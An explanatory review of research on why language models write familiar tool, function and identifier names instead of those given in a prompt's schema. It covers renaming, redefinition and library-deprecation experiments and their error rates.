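# Why language models prefer familiar names over the schemas they are given

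## How a supplied schema competes with learned naming habits

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on large amounts of writing and code, from which it learns to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, given what came before. Many applications now use these models to operate other software. In tool calling, also known as function calling, a developer gives the model a list of operations that a program can perform, such as looking up the weather or sending an email, and the model requests one by writing its name and inputs.

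The developer's program recognises only the names on the list, but the training data contained many other names for the same operations. Models sometimes write one of those other names, even though the right one is in the prompt. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure schema misalignment and traces it to naming conventions that small models learned in training. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a form of tool hallucination, a category that also includes calls to the wrong tool and calls with bad inputs.

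### How the schema reaches the model

A *tool schema* describes one tool: its name, what it does, and the names, types and meanings of its parameters, the inputs it accepts. In Anthropic's *Define tools*, the documentation for developers building on its Claude models, the description is written in plain language and the parameters in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data. The name can be any string of up to 128 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, and the software handles an odd name as well as a conventional one.

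The model receives these fields as text, in the same prompt as the user's request. Anthropic's interface builds a block of opening instructions that includes the tool definitions. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, its interface likewise inserts the definitions into the opening message, in a syntax the model saw in training, and bills the developer for the extra text.

OpenAI (2025) has published the exact prompt layout for its gpt-oss models, called the harmony format. Rendering software converts each JSON definition into a few lines that resemble TypeScript. Each description becomes a comment above the item it explains, and the developer's tools all go in a group usually named "functions". OpenAI recommends this grouping to avoid conflicts with other tools the model may have seen in training. It also trained gpt-oss to use two of its own tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter,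 and advises developers who offer them to copy the original definitions for better reliability. In giving this advice, OpenAI assumes that a model learns during training how a tool should look.

### Writing a name one token at a time

A model answers by extending the text one *token* (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one and appends it. A tool call is also text, and the model generates it the same way. For example, a weather request in the harmony format begins with "to=functions.get_current_weather", followed by the inputs as JSON.

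The schema affects the call only by changing the probabilities of the next token, as any other text in the prompt does. The exception is constrained decoding, in which the software forbids every next token that would break a grammar or schema. Without constrained decoding, nothing checks the function name until the developer's program reads the finished call and searches for a function with that name. In OpenAI's sample code, a name that matches nothing raises an "Unknown function" error.

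The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so two names compete mainly at the first token where they differ. Once a model has written "send", it is very likely to continue with "_email" and can no longer produce msg_dispatch. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, with a tool list in which four names began with "get". They altered the internal state of eight models just before the first token to push a weather request towards get_news. The change could affect only that first token, which is "get" in both get_news and get_weather, so the models wrote "get" as they would have anyway and then completed it as get_weather.

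### The email example

In an example from Qi and colleagues, a user asks a model to email their boss and supplies the address, subject and text. The model has two tools, send_email and search_recipes. The first has the description "Send an email to a recipient" and the parameters recipient, subject and message. The second finds recipes from a list of ingredients. Qi and colleagues then rename send_email to msg_dispatch and leave everything else unchanged, including its description and parameters.

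A person reading the list would have no trouble, since only one of the two tools involves email. A model may still write send_email, a name conventional enough to appear in the sample code of OpenAI's guide.

Here msg_dispatch is the *supplied name*, the name used in the prompt's schema. The *familiar name*, assumed here to be send_email, is the one a model tends to produce for the same function when it sees no schema. A *conflict* occurs when the two names differ. Before the renaming there was no conflict, and a model could have produced the right call from habit alone. Correct calls to conventionally named tools are therefore weak evidence that a model follows its schema.

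### The competition as a sum of log-odds

A simple way to picture the conflict treats it as a sum of two quantities. The first is the *prior*: the probabilities a model gives to outputs because of its training, before the prompt's definitions have any effect. The second is the evidence that the prompt adds. For the two names in the example,

log-odds of msg_dispatch over send_email = prior log-odds + evidence from the prompt.

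The odds are the probability of msg_dispatch divided by the probability of send_email, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, measured in nats. In Bayes' rule, the evidence term is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable this prompt would be if msg_dispatch were the right name than if send_email were. If these are the only two candidate names, total log-odds of L nats give msg_dispatch a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

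As an invented example, suppose the prior favours send_email over msg_dispatch by 9 nats, or about 8,100 to 1 without a tool list. If the tool list supplies 11 nats of evidence for msg_dispatch, the total is 2 nats in favour of msg_dispatch. The odds are then 7.4 to 1, and the model writes the supplied name with a probability of 88%. If the tool list supplies only 8 nats, perhaps because the description is vaguer, the total is 1 nat against msg_dispatch, and the probability falls to 27%.

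Losing three nats had a large effect in that example because the two terms nearly cancelled. Had the evidence been 20 nats, the same loss would have moved the probability from 99.998% to 99.97%, a change no ordinary test would detect. On this account, a strong prior can go unnoticed while the model performs well, until a change in the prompt brings the two terms close together. The effect also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, as many experiments require, a probability of 88% gives the right call every time and 27% gives the wrong call every time.

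The sum is a model of the process, not an established mechanism. Its best support comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how readily it continued in that voice. An equation of the form above, with evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. However, the equation had four adjustable numbers, including the prior, which they estimated from the behaviour they wanted to explain. They also fitted averages, considered only two-way choices, and left open how a network might carry out the computation. None of the tasks involved tool names.

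Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found a compatible result with biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Given enough example flips, models broadly updated as Bayes' rule prescribes, and most deviations came from poor priors. But the examples outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. A tool schema is more like an instruction than a series of examples, because it states a name but usually shows no calls that use it. It is therefore an open question how many nats of evidence a single definition provides.

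Studies of facts show roughly the same pattern. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines prompts that contradict something a model learned in training. It reports that each unit of log-popularity, a rough measure of how often the training data mentioned the subject, cut the odds of following the prompt by 31–40%. A sum of log-odds would produce this kind of constant proportional cut.

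Other measurements count against a literal reading. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave familiar words new definitions and measured how far the old associations interfered. If the terms added, each extra nat of prior preference for the old association should reduce support for the new meaning by one nat, but the measured reduction was about 0.1 nat. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, gave models of 7 and 8 billion parameters sequences that had stopped fitting a simple rule, and asked whether to accept a penalty for using a richer set of rules. The simple rule's failures changed the models' predictions, but when the models had only the observations and the penalties to go on, their decisions stayed the same. Evidence in a prompt can therefore shift some of a model's probabilities without changing a choice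 that should depend on that evidence.

How models resolve this conflict internally is also unclear. Some researchers have identified attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that seemed to promote either the prompt's content or the memorised answer. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that such heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of several interventions do not necessarily add up. Treating the two influences as a sum is therefore useful for predicting that a stronger prior should mean more errors under conflict, but not for predicting how many more.

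### Five kinds of error

Reports of failed tool calls often merge errors that have different causes. In the email example, with msg_dispatch and search_recipes on offer, they look like this:

| Error | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Invented tool name | A call to send_email, which is no longer on the list |
| Wrong-tool error | A call to search_recipes |
| Invented parameter name | A call to msg_dispatch with the address under "to" instead of "recipient" |
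| Wrong parameter value | A call to msg_dispatch with the wrong address under "recipient" |
| Malformed output | A call with a missing bracket, or a sentence where the call should be |

Familiarity is most directly relevant when a model invents a tool or parameter name. It can also lead the model to call the wrong tool if the familiar name belongs to another tool on the list. It has much less to do with mistyped addresses.

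Published error rates seldom separate errors this way. Qi and colleagues' tool-selection error rate, the share of requests on which a model names an unavailable or incorrect tool, combines the first two rows. This hardly matters in the email example, because a model that fails to find msg_dispatch is unlikely to choose the recipe search tool instead, but it matters a good deal when the listed tools are similar. Their rate for parameter values also combines wrong values with missing parameters and wrong data types. It can count one mistake twice, since a model that writes "to" for "recipient" has both invented a parameter and left out a required one. Lee and colleagues separate invented tool names from wrong choices, and divide wrong choices by whether the chosen tool does something similar or unrelated.

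### Rival explanations

A model may fail after a renaming because the new name is unclear, not because it fell back on a familiar one. "Dispatch" could refer to a text message or to an entry in a queue, and a person might hesitate over it too. OpenAI advises developers to ask whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model receives. Clarity and familiarity are hard to separate because clear names are often familiar too. Lee and colleagues renamed 199 tools to suit a model's habits. Three human annotators, who did not know which names were new, preferred the new names in just over half of their judgements and the originals in about a tenth. One of the new names, ascii_converter, is clearer to people as well than the original, Figlet.

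Renaming can also remove information. Qi and colleagues required that a replacement name share no content words with the original, so that the model could not guess the function from a leftover keyword. In the msg_dispatch version, the description supplies the missing information. In a harsher version of the same example, the tool is called notify_relay and its description promises to deliver a message "through a communication channel", so the word "email" appears in neither. An error there may occur because the schema no longer contains what the model needs. An explanation based on familiarity leads to a narrower prediction than one based on lost information or an unclear name: the wrong output should be the name the model writes when it has no tool list, and it should appear more often where the model's preference for that name is stronger.

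Long prompts are another possible cause, since more tools add more text and more options for the model to confuse. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Qi and colleagues capped every list at ten tools so that differences between their versions would not be due to length.

Finally, a model may choose the right tool but write a call that can't be parsed. Lee and colleagues constrained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to produce valid output on RoTBench, a test of tool use. Its accuracy at choosing tools rose from 49.5% to 78.1%, which they attribute to the removal of format errors. That is plausible, but the same constraint also prevented the model from writing tool names that were not on the list, which may also explain part of the gain.

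## Experiments that redefine familiar words, operators and code identifiers

Renaming a tool can change several things at once, so a failed call has many possible explanations. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by keeping a familiar word and changing its meaning. They state the new meaning in the prompt, so the model has the information it needs, and check whether it uses that meaning or the one it learned in training.

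### A matched test with redefined words

Wang's experiment is the most tightly controlled of these. One prompt gives a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then tells the model to use only this glossary to complete the phrase "a word related to 'doctor' is". The right answer is "forest", but the familiar association is "hospital". A control prompt is identical except that a neutral word such as "class" replaces "doctor" in both places. The right answer is still "forest", but the prompt no longer contains a word strongly associated with "hospital".

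The score for each prompt is the log-probability of "forest" minus the log-probability of "hospital", in nats. Interference is the average score on the neutral prompts minus the score on the conflict prompt. A positive value means the familiar word weakened the model's preference for the right answer.

Wang wrote 176 items in four groups: antonyms (small means big), arbitrary pairs (doctor means forest), words with several senses (jaguar means car) and technical terms (thread means process). Each item appeared in four framings: as a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document and a definition for one passage. Wang ran all 704 prompts on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

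Mean interference was positive in every model, from 1.31 nats in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 nats in the base Qwen2.5-7B. (Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and a base model has not had it.) The familiar word lowered the odds of the right answer by a factor of between 4 and 15. Arbitrary pairs produced the most interference, at 3.97 nats, and antonyms the least, at 1.16. Interference also varied with framing, averaging 3.15 nats for the game rule and 1.75 for the technical document.

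Interference can be large even when the right answer remains the more likely one. For the doctor item in its glossary framing, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B favoured "forest" over "hospital" by an average of 16.6 nats on the neutral prompts and by 8.0 nats on the conflict prompt. The odds fell from about 17 million to 1 down to about 3,000 to 1. A test that recorded only the more likely of the two words would have found no difference.

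To measure the prior, Wang removed the definition, asked for a word related to "doctor", and recorded how strongly the model preferred "hospital" to "forest". Each extra nat of this preference predicted 0.114 nats more interference (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15), after adjustment for word frequency, token count, framing, item type, model family, model size and instruction tuning. An analysis that allowed for variation among both items and models gave the same slope but a much wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.21.

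The relationship did not hold for antonyms, where the slope was only 0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the other three groups, the slope was between 0.15 and 0.20. The antonym prompts also asked for a synonym instead of a related word, so either the type of item or the wording could explain the difference. Wang's activation patching copied internal activations from neutral prompts into conflict prompts. It used only antonyms, so it cannot explain the slopes in the other groups.

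This is good evidence that learned associations interfere with an explicit definition, and that stronger associations usually interfere more. It gives no error rate, because Wang compared the probabilities of two chosen words rather than having the models generate text freely.

### Redefined operators in recent models

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) graded complete answers from three commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The 30 questions are about digital logic, the algebra of true and false values that describes circuits. Some redefine an operator or component. Others omit necessary information or contain a contradiction, and a correct answer has to point out the problem.

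One question changes the meaning of two letters written side by side, so that AB means "A or B" instead of "A and B". It asks the model to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A" and the plus sign means "or". The expression is always true under the new definition, but simplifies to B under the usual one. Claude applied the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B.

Another question describes a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. ChatGPT accepted the description, but Claude rejected it and used the standard definition. Thota and colleagues count Claude's answer as an error, but it differs from returning to the standard definition without noticing, since Claude may have thought the user had made a mistake.

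Claude and ChatGPT scored 90% overall and Gemini 80%. On the seven questions with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each answered six correctly (86%) and Gemini five (71%), so a single answer would change a score by 14 points.

The published error counts are also inconsistent. The percentages in the table of error types should total 100% for each model, but they total 33% for Claude, 67% for ChatGPT and 100% for Gemini. A separate list of failed questions shows eight wrong answers for Gemini, although its score of 80% means it got only six wrong. The test does show that recent models sometimes ignore a definition in a short, simple question, but it is too small and its reporting too inconsistent to establish how often this happens or which model does it least.

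### Swapped function names in Python

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. It uses the fact that Python lets a programmer reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line "len, print = print, len", len prints text and print measures length. The researchers collected 1,000 functions from public code repositories, each with a written description and at least two built-in functions. They placed a swap line above each function and prepared two versions of its body: the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and a correct version with the two names exchanged.

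They then measured which version each model assigned a higher probability. It was the wrong version every time, so every model's accuracy was zero. Larger models in two general text families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, tended to favour the wrong version more strongly. Size made little difference in Salesforce's CodeGen family, which specialises in code.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues could not get probabilities from the chat models of the time, so they showed the models both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would have scored 50%. Anthropic's two Claude models scored 10% to 18%, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored under 4%. Hints in a few manual conversations did not lead OpenAI's chat models to the right code either.

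The design has a weakness as a test of naming habits, because the wrong version was real code from a public repository that a model might have seen in training. A model that had memorised the function would prefer the wrong version whatever its habits with `len` and `print`.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still presents the swap as an example and credits the 2023 experiment. The zero accuracy therefore comes from models that developers have long since replaced. The operator test gives some reason to expect better from current models, since all three models tested followed most of the redefinitions. However, it used different tasks and different scoring.

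### Code with missing or misleading names

Another group of experiments changes the names a programmer chose and leaves Python's own functions alone. Renaming variables doesn't change the right answer, because a program normally behaves the same way whatever they are called. The most useful designs compare meaningless names with misleading ones. Both remove a clue, but misleading names also suggest a wrong answer. If they lower accuracy more than meaningless names do, the model is following what they suggest.

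Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, first asked four models to summarise programs before and after renaming. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. On a set of realistic classes (bundles of related functions), renaming lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. On short competition programs, where a typical variable name has two characters, no model's score fell by more than six points. These losses are mostly what one would expect, because a class's name often explains its purpose and renaming removes that information.

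Le and colleagues then asked the models to predict a program's output, which depends only on what the code does. On 96 competition programs, misleading names still lowered the four models' accuracy by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, while names made of characters that look alike lowered it by 7.5 to 23.8 points. A preference for familiar meanings would not predict this pattern, because the look-alike names suggest no wrong meaning. Much of the loss from them probably came from the difficulty of telling them apart. Results on 37 larger programs were mixed.

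In a follow-up test for memorisation, Le and colleagues gave the same programs new inputs that changed the correct outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. Llama 4 Maverick did so for nine competition programs with their original names, but for only three with misleading names. The counts are small, but familiar names may help a model recall a memorised answer.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence that names can lead a model to a particular wrong answer. They gave each program names taken from a second, unrelated program, then had the model choose between a correct description of the code and a description of the program the names came from.

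| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as var0 | Names from another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models lost almost nothing when placeholders replaced the names, which means they could identify the program from its structure. The same models lost 20 to 25 points when the names came from another program, a loss that missing information cannot explain. In a separate example, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that computed an average deviation. When the function was named even_odd_count, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers.

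When Shen and colleagues replaced a single name in each program, changing the function's name damaged the summaries more than changing the name of a parameter or variable, even though the function's name usually appeared only once. They also warned the models that names might be unreliable and asked them to substitute placeholders before answering. This narrowed the gap between results with original and misleading names but did not close it.

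The effect nearly disappeared when a few lines of code could settle the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the data types of 317 variables, all of which were clear from the surrounding code. Replacing the original names with placeholders or misleading names changed accuracy by about three points at most, sometimes improving it, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models were old and the question was easy, but misleading names still seem to reduce accuracy most when a model has to interpret a program as a whole.

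People also rely on names, so they make a useful comparison. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave small models 20 short programs that an earlier study had given to 50 computer science students. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading names. SmolLM3-3B showed the same pattern, with 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The students' average changed little, at 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%. Most of the other models scored too low for a meaningful comparison.

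### New documentation, old function calls

Changes to software libraries are a closer parallel to renamed tools. Developers regularly rename, replace or alter a library's functions, and the training data of a model trained before the change covers only the old version. A programmer can put the new documentation in the prompt, where it serves the same purpose as a tool schema.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) simulated such changes. They had three Llama 3 models solve Python exercises and picked out functions that the models had used. They then set the exercises again with a notice that one of these functions had a replacement, named "new_" followed by the old name. The replacement supposedly worked exactly the same way, so the model only had to write the new name.

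The 8-billion-parameter model used only the new name in 26% of its answers, only the old name in 52% and both in 14%. The 1-billion-parameter model used only the new name in 2% and only the old name in 83%. This experiment comes closest in this group to testing whether a model copies a supplied name instead of using a familiar one.

However, the notice conflicts with real Python, which has no function called new_len, so code that calls it will fail. A model trained to write working programs could therefore treat the notice as false. It has no comparable reason to treat a tool on its list as nonexistent.

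*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries, all made after the models' training data ended. In 45 cases the developers had removed a function or discouraged its use, and recommended another. In 128 they had changed a function's name, parameters or return type, and in 97 they had added a new function. For each change, the models had to write an example that used the updated function.

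When the prompt contained only a short notice of the change, 75% of the answers made some attempt to follow it. Full documentation raised this to 93%. The increase was largest for replaced functions, from 59% to 95%. A notice for these functions can be as direct as an instruction to use numpy.histogram in place of scipy.histogram, so briefly mentioning the right name was often not enough.

Even with full documentation, only 66% of the answers that followed the change worked. The failure rate overstates the influence of familiar usage, because it includes ordinary programming mistakes. Ashik and colleagues classified failures from their most elaborate prompt and found that 48% were unrelated to the change.

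That prompt also told the model to reason about the documentation first and to check its code afterwards. Out of 2,970 answers, 195 still ignored the change. Their published percentages imply the following breakdown:

| Type of change | Answers that ignored it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Function replaced by another | 3 of 495 | 0.6% |
| New function added | 19 of 1,067 | 1.8% |
| Existing function altered | 173 of 1,408 | 12.3% |

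Models switched to a different function far more often than they used a familiar function in a new way. In 43% of the failures with altered functions, the model called the right function but did not apply the change to its parameters. The function's familiar name may prompt the model to use the old parameters. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since many of the recommended replacements were older functions that the models had already learned.

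Ashik and colleagues classified only 16% of the 195 failures, or about 1% of all answers, as use of the old function. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because they put some similar errors in another category. For example, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for unique_values, a function added in version 2.0 of the NumPy library, but it called the older function unique and used unique_values as a variable name. With newly added functions, 63% of the failures involved a function that did not exist, much like an invented tool name.

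*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) studies the same problem by giving each answer a lenient score, which accepts outdated calls that still work, and a strict score, which accepts only current ones. Of the methods compared, putting retrieved documentation in the prompt gave the smallest gap between the two scores, 3.66 percentage points. Like the results from Ashik and colleagues, this suggests that good documentation removes most outdated calls but not all of them.

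### Whether larger models do better

The Python swap was part of a 2023 debate about the effects of model size. It followed the format of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One task in that competition redefined familiar words and symbols, and as with the Python swap, larger models were more likely to keep the usual meaning. In the same year, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported the opposite in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They gave models examples with reversed labels, so that a positive review counted as negative, and larger models were better at following them.

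Later results also point in both directions:

| Test | Models compared | Change from smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced Python function (Bae and colleagues) | Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Answers with only the new name rose from 2% to 26% |
| Contradicted capital city (Bae and colleagues) | Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Answers that followed the prompt fell from 48% to 0.5% |
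| Altered library function, with documentation (Ashik and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 to 33 billion parameters | Answers that followed the change rose from 72% to 91% |
| Redefined words (Wang) | Qwen2.5 base, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Interference rose from 2.31 to 2.71 nats |
| Redefined words (Wang) | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Interference fell from 2.58 to 1.72 nats |

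A larger model usually has stronger priors, but it is also better at using what the prompt contains. Which effect matters more seems to depend on the task. Bae and colleagues found opposite trends in the same three models. On the Python exercises, the larger models were more likely to adopt the new function. When a prompt gave the wrong capital for a country, the larger models were more likely to ignore it. They also ignored more false claims about Olympic winners, but the largest model still accepted 77% of those claims, presumably because it knew the winners less well than the capitals.

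The capital-city result is not really a failure, since a user who asks for a country's capital presumably wants the real one. Unlike a false statement about the world, a tool schema is true by definition, because the developer decides what each tool is called.

Instruction tuning may explain part of the disagreement. In Wang's regression, interference was lower in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. In the raw averages, however, larger models had less interference only if they were instruction-tuned. Between the smaller and larger Gemma models, interference rose from 1.67 to 2.33 nats in the base versions and fell from 2.56 to 1.31 nats in the instruction-tuned versions. The Qwen models followed the same pattern. Perhaps size strengthens learned associations, while instruction tuning teaches the larger models to set them aside. This is a guess, because the data cover only two sizes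 in each of two families, and none of these comparisons includes a current frontier model.

### From redefined words to tool names

These experiments matter for tool calling mainly because they isolate the conflict between a word's familiar meaning and its new definition. Wang's neutral prompts and the placeholder names in Shen and colleagues' programs remove the familiar word but keep the task the same. Any difference in performance is then hard to attribute to an unclear description or a long prompt.

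Most of these experiments test whether a model can apply a new meaning or recognise the right continuation, whereas a tool call requires it to copy a supplied name exactly. Only the library experiments come close to testing this, and their notices often mention both the old function and the new one.

Copying a tool name could be easier than following a redefinition. A prompt that redefines "doctor" has to contain the word, which is associated with hospitals, and a program that swaps len and print must still use both names. In the email example, the name send_email appears nowhere in the prompt. On the other hand, a redefinition makes the change explicit, while nothing in a list that contains msg_dispatch indicates that send_email is unavailable.

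## Experiments that rename tools and parameters

A renaming experiment gives a model a tool with an unusual name and checks whether the model writes that name. The most detailed recent one, by Qi and colleagues, is the source of the email example. They took about 1,000 requests from two public tests of tool calling, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and Seal-Tools, and prepared six versions of the tool list for each request. Every model answered every version three times, using a different random seed each time.

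### Six versions of each tool list

Five of the versions differ only in how they present the correct tool. The sixth leaves that tool alone and adds others beside it. For the email request, the versions are:

| Version | Tool name | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | send_email | Send an email to a recipient | recipient, subject, message |
| Tool renamed | msg_dispatch | Unchanged | Unchanged |
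| Description rewritten | send_email | Refers to SMTP, a protocol for sending email, but not to "email" | Unchanged |
| Parameters renamed | send_email | Unchanged | target_addr, msg_title, content_payload |
| All changed | notify_relay | Refers to delivering a message, but not to email | Renamed and in a new order |
| Similar tools added | send_email, plus send_email_template and email_draft_manager | Unchanged | Unchanged |

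A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, drafted the new wording. Two of the researchers corrected the drafts separately and then settled their differences, which affected 8.3% of entries. Automated checks confirmed that every list still included the correct tool and its required parameters, so a valid answer was always possible. The checks could not confirm that a person would recognise the tool, which is doubtful for notify_relay.

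### Error rates after each change

Qi and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and four stronger recent ones. The first four columns below show the tool-selection error rate. The last two show the share of requests with any error in the call, because new parameter names can cause errors even when the model selects the right tool.

| Model | Original | Tool renamed | Description rewritten | Similar tools added | Parameters renamed (any error) | All changed (any error) |
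|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7% | 50.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 29.3% | 36.0% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% | 22.6% | 34.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 28.4% |

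Renaming a single tool more than doubled the tool-selection error rate in all six models. It increased errors more than rewriting the description or adding similar tools did. The four stronger models made far fewer errors on the original lists, but GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of them, still failed on about one request in five after the renaming. These four models ran with written reasoning turned off. Their error rates could be lower with it on, because a model might then check whether send_email is on the list before calling it.

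Whether stronger models are less sensitive to renaming depends on how the effect is measured. Renaming raised error rates by 28 percentage points in the two small models and by 16 to 23 points in the stronger ones. But it multiplied the odds of an error by 3.5 and 3.8 in the small models and by 4.9 to 7.1 in the stronger ones. Size within a model family made only a modest difference. Error rates rose by 27.7 points for Llama with 8 billion parameters and 24.4 with 70 billion, and by 28.1 points for Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and 23.6 with 27 billion. Stronger models make fewer errors of every kind, but these results don't show that they have a special ability to handle unfamiliar names.

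The figures for renamed parameters need a different baseline, because they include errors in the inputs. Qi and colleagues report input errors separately for the two small models, and we can calculate from these that 32% of Llama's calls and 29% of Qwen's had some error with the original names. Renaming the parameters raised these shares to 46% and 43%. It had little effect on which tool the models chose, but among calls to the right tool, the share with an input error rose from about 12% for both models to 27% for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

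A follow-up with 400 requests separates invented parameter names from other input errors. It keeps each tool's name and stated purpose but changes how a program must call it. For example, a date changes from one piece of text to three numbers, or a temperature changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When Llama chose the right tool, 11.2% of its calls contained an invented parameter name, 19.4% left out a required parameter or used the wrong type, and 12.8% had a wrong value. One call can contain several of these errors. Qwen's figures were within two percentage points of Llama's. Habit could explain many of the missing parameters and wrong types, since a model that writes a date in the usual form would produce them. But there are no error rates for the same requests before the change, so it is unclear how much the new format increased errors.

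### Invented names and wrong tools

The tool-selection error rate doesn't show how often a model wrote the old name. Qi and colleagues illustrate their paper with a call to a tool's old name, but their appendices don't separate invented names from wrong-tool errors. Many of their lists contain tools closely related to the correct one, so a model could make either error.

One request is for the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar on January 1, 2022. The tool list originally contains currency_conversion.convert, currency_conversion.get_latest_rate and currency_conversion.get_rate. Only get_rate accepts a date, and it is renamed fx_historical_lookup. The other two keep their names. A model might mistakenly call get_rate, which is no longer on the list, or get_latest_rate, which is on the list but gives today's rate.

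Once a model has written "currency_conversion", it can only complete the name as the missing tool, which is an invented name, or as one of the two that remain, which is a wrong-tool error. Familiarity can therefore cause either error, and counting only invented names would understate its influence.

However, the models also choose wrong tools when nothing is renamed. Adding two or three similar tools raised error rates by 10 to 17 points, even though the correct tool kept its original name. Another test used 240 BFCL requests in pairs that shared a tool list but needed different tools, such as one for a country's capital and one for its largest city. With the original names, Llama chose wrongly on 43% of these requests and Qwen on 39%. When Qi and colleagues gave the two models 348 requests that no listed tool could handle, Llama still called a tool 41% of the time and Qwen 37%.

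Some of the increase after renaming could therefore come from models that fail to recognise the renamed tool and choose a similar one instead. The published rates are not enough to determine how much.

### Whether lost information explains the errors

The new tool names share no content words with the old ones, so some errors may occur simply because the model has less information.

Excluding input errors, the tool-selection error rate was about 47% for Llama and 42% for Qwen in the version with everything changed, against 50% and 48% after renaming alone. This suggests that lost information is not the main cause, because changing everything removes information from the description as well as the name and should therefore have led to more errors. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions sometimes use different new names, such as msg_dispatch and notify_relay. Descriptions do matter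 when the tool keeps its name, since rewriting them raised the error rate by 5 to 10 points across the six models.

Other experiments use different kinds of replacement name, which change more than familiarity:

| Replacement name | Example | Clue to the tool's function | Easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered label | function_01 | None | Yes |
| Random string | 5GOSZE6r | None | No |
| Unfamiliar but meaningful name | msg_dispatch | Partial | Yes |
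| Misleading name | "search" for an action that clicks | Wrong | Yes |

Replacing names with numbered labels best isolates the effect of losing the information that names carry. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) did this for every tool and parameter name in 2,501 BFCL requests but left the descriptions unchanged. For example, forecast(city, date) became function_01(arg_01, arg_02). The share of completely correct calls fell from 63.7% to 61.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.2% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-4B.

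Like msg_dispatch, a label such as function_01 differs from the familiar name, and it conveys even less about the tool. Yet these labels lowered scores by about two points, while the renaming by Qi and colleagues lowered them by 16 to 28. Small models can evidently find most tools from their descriptions alone, so the lack of a helpful name is unlikely to explain the larger loss.

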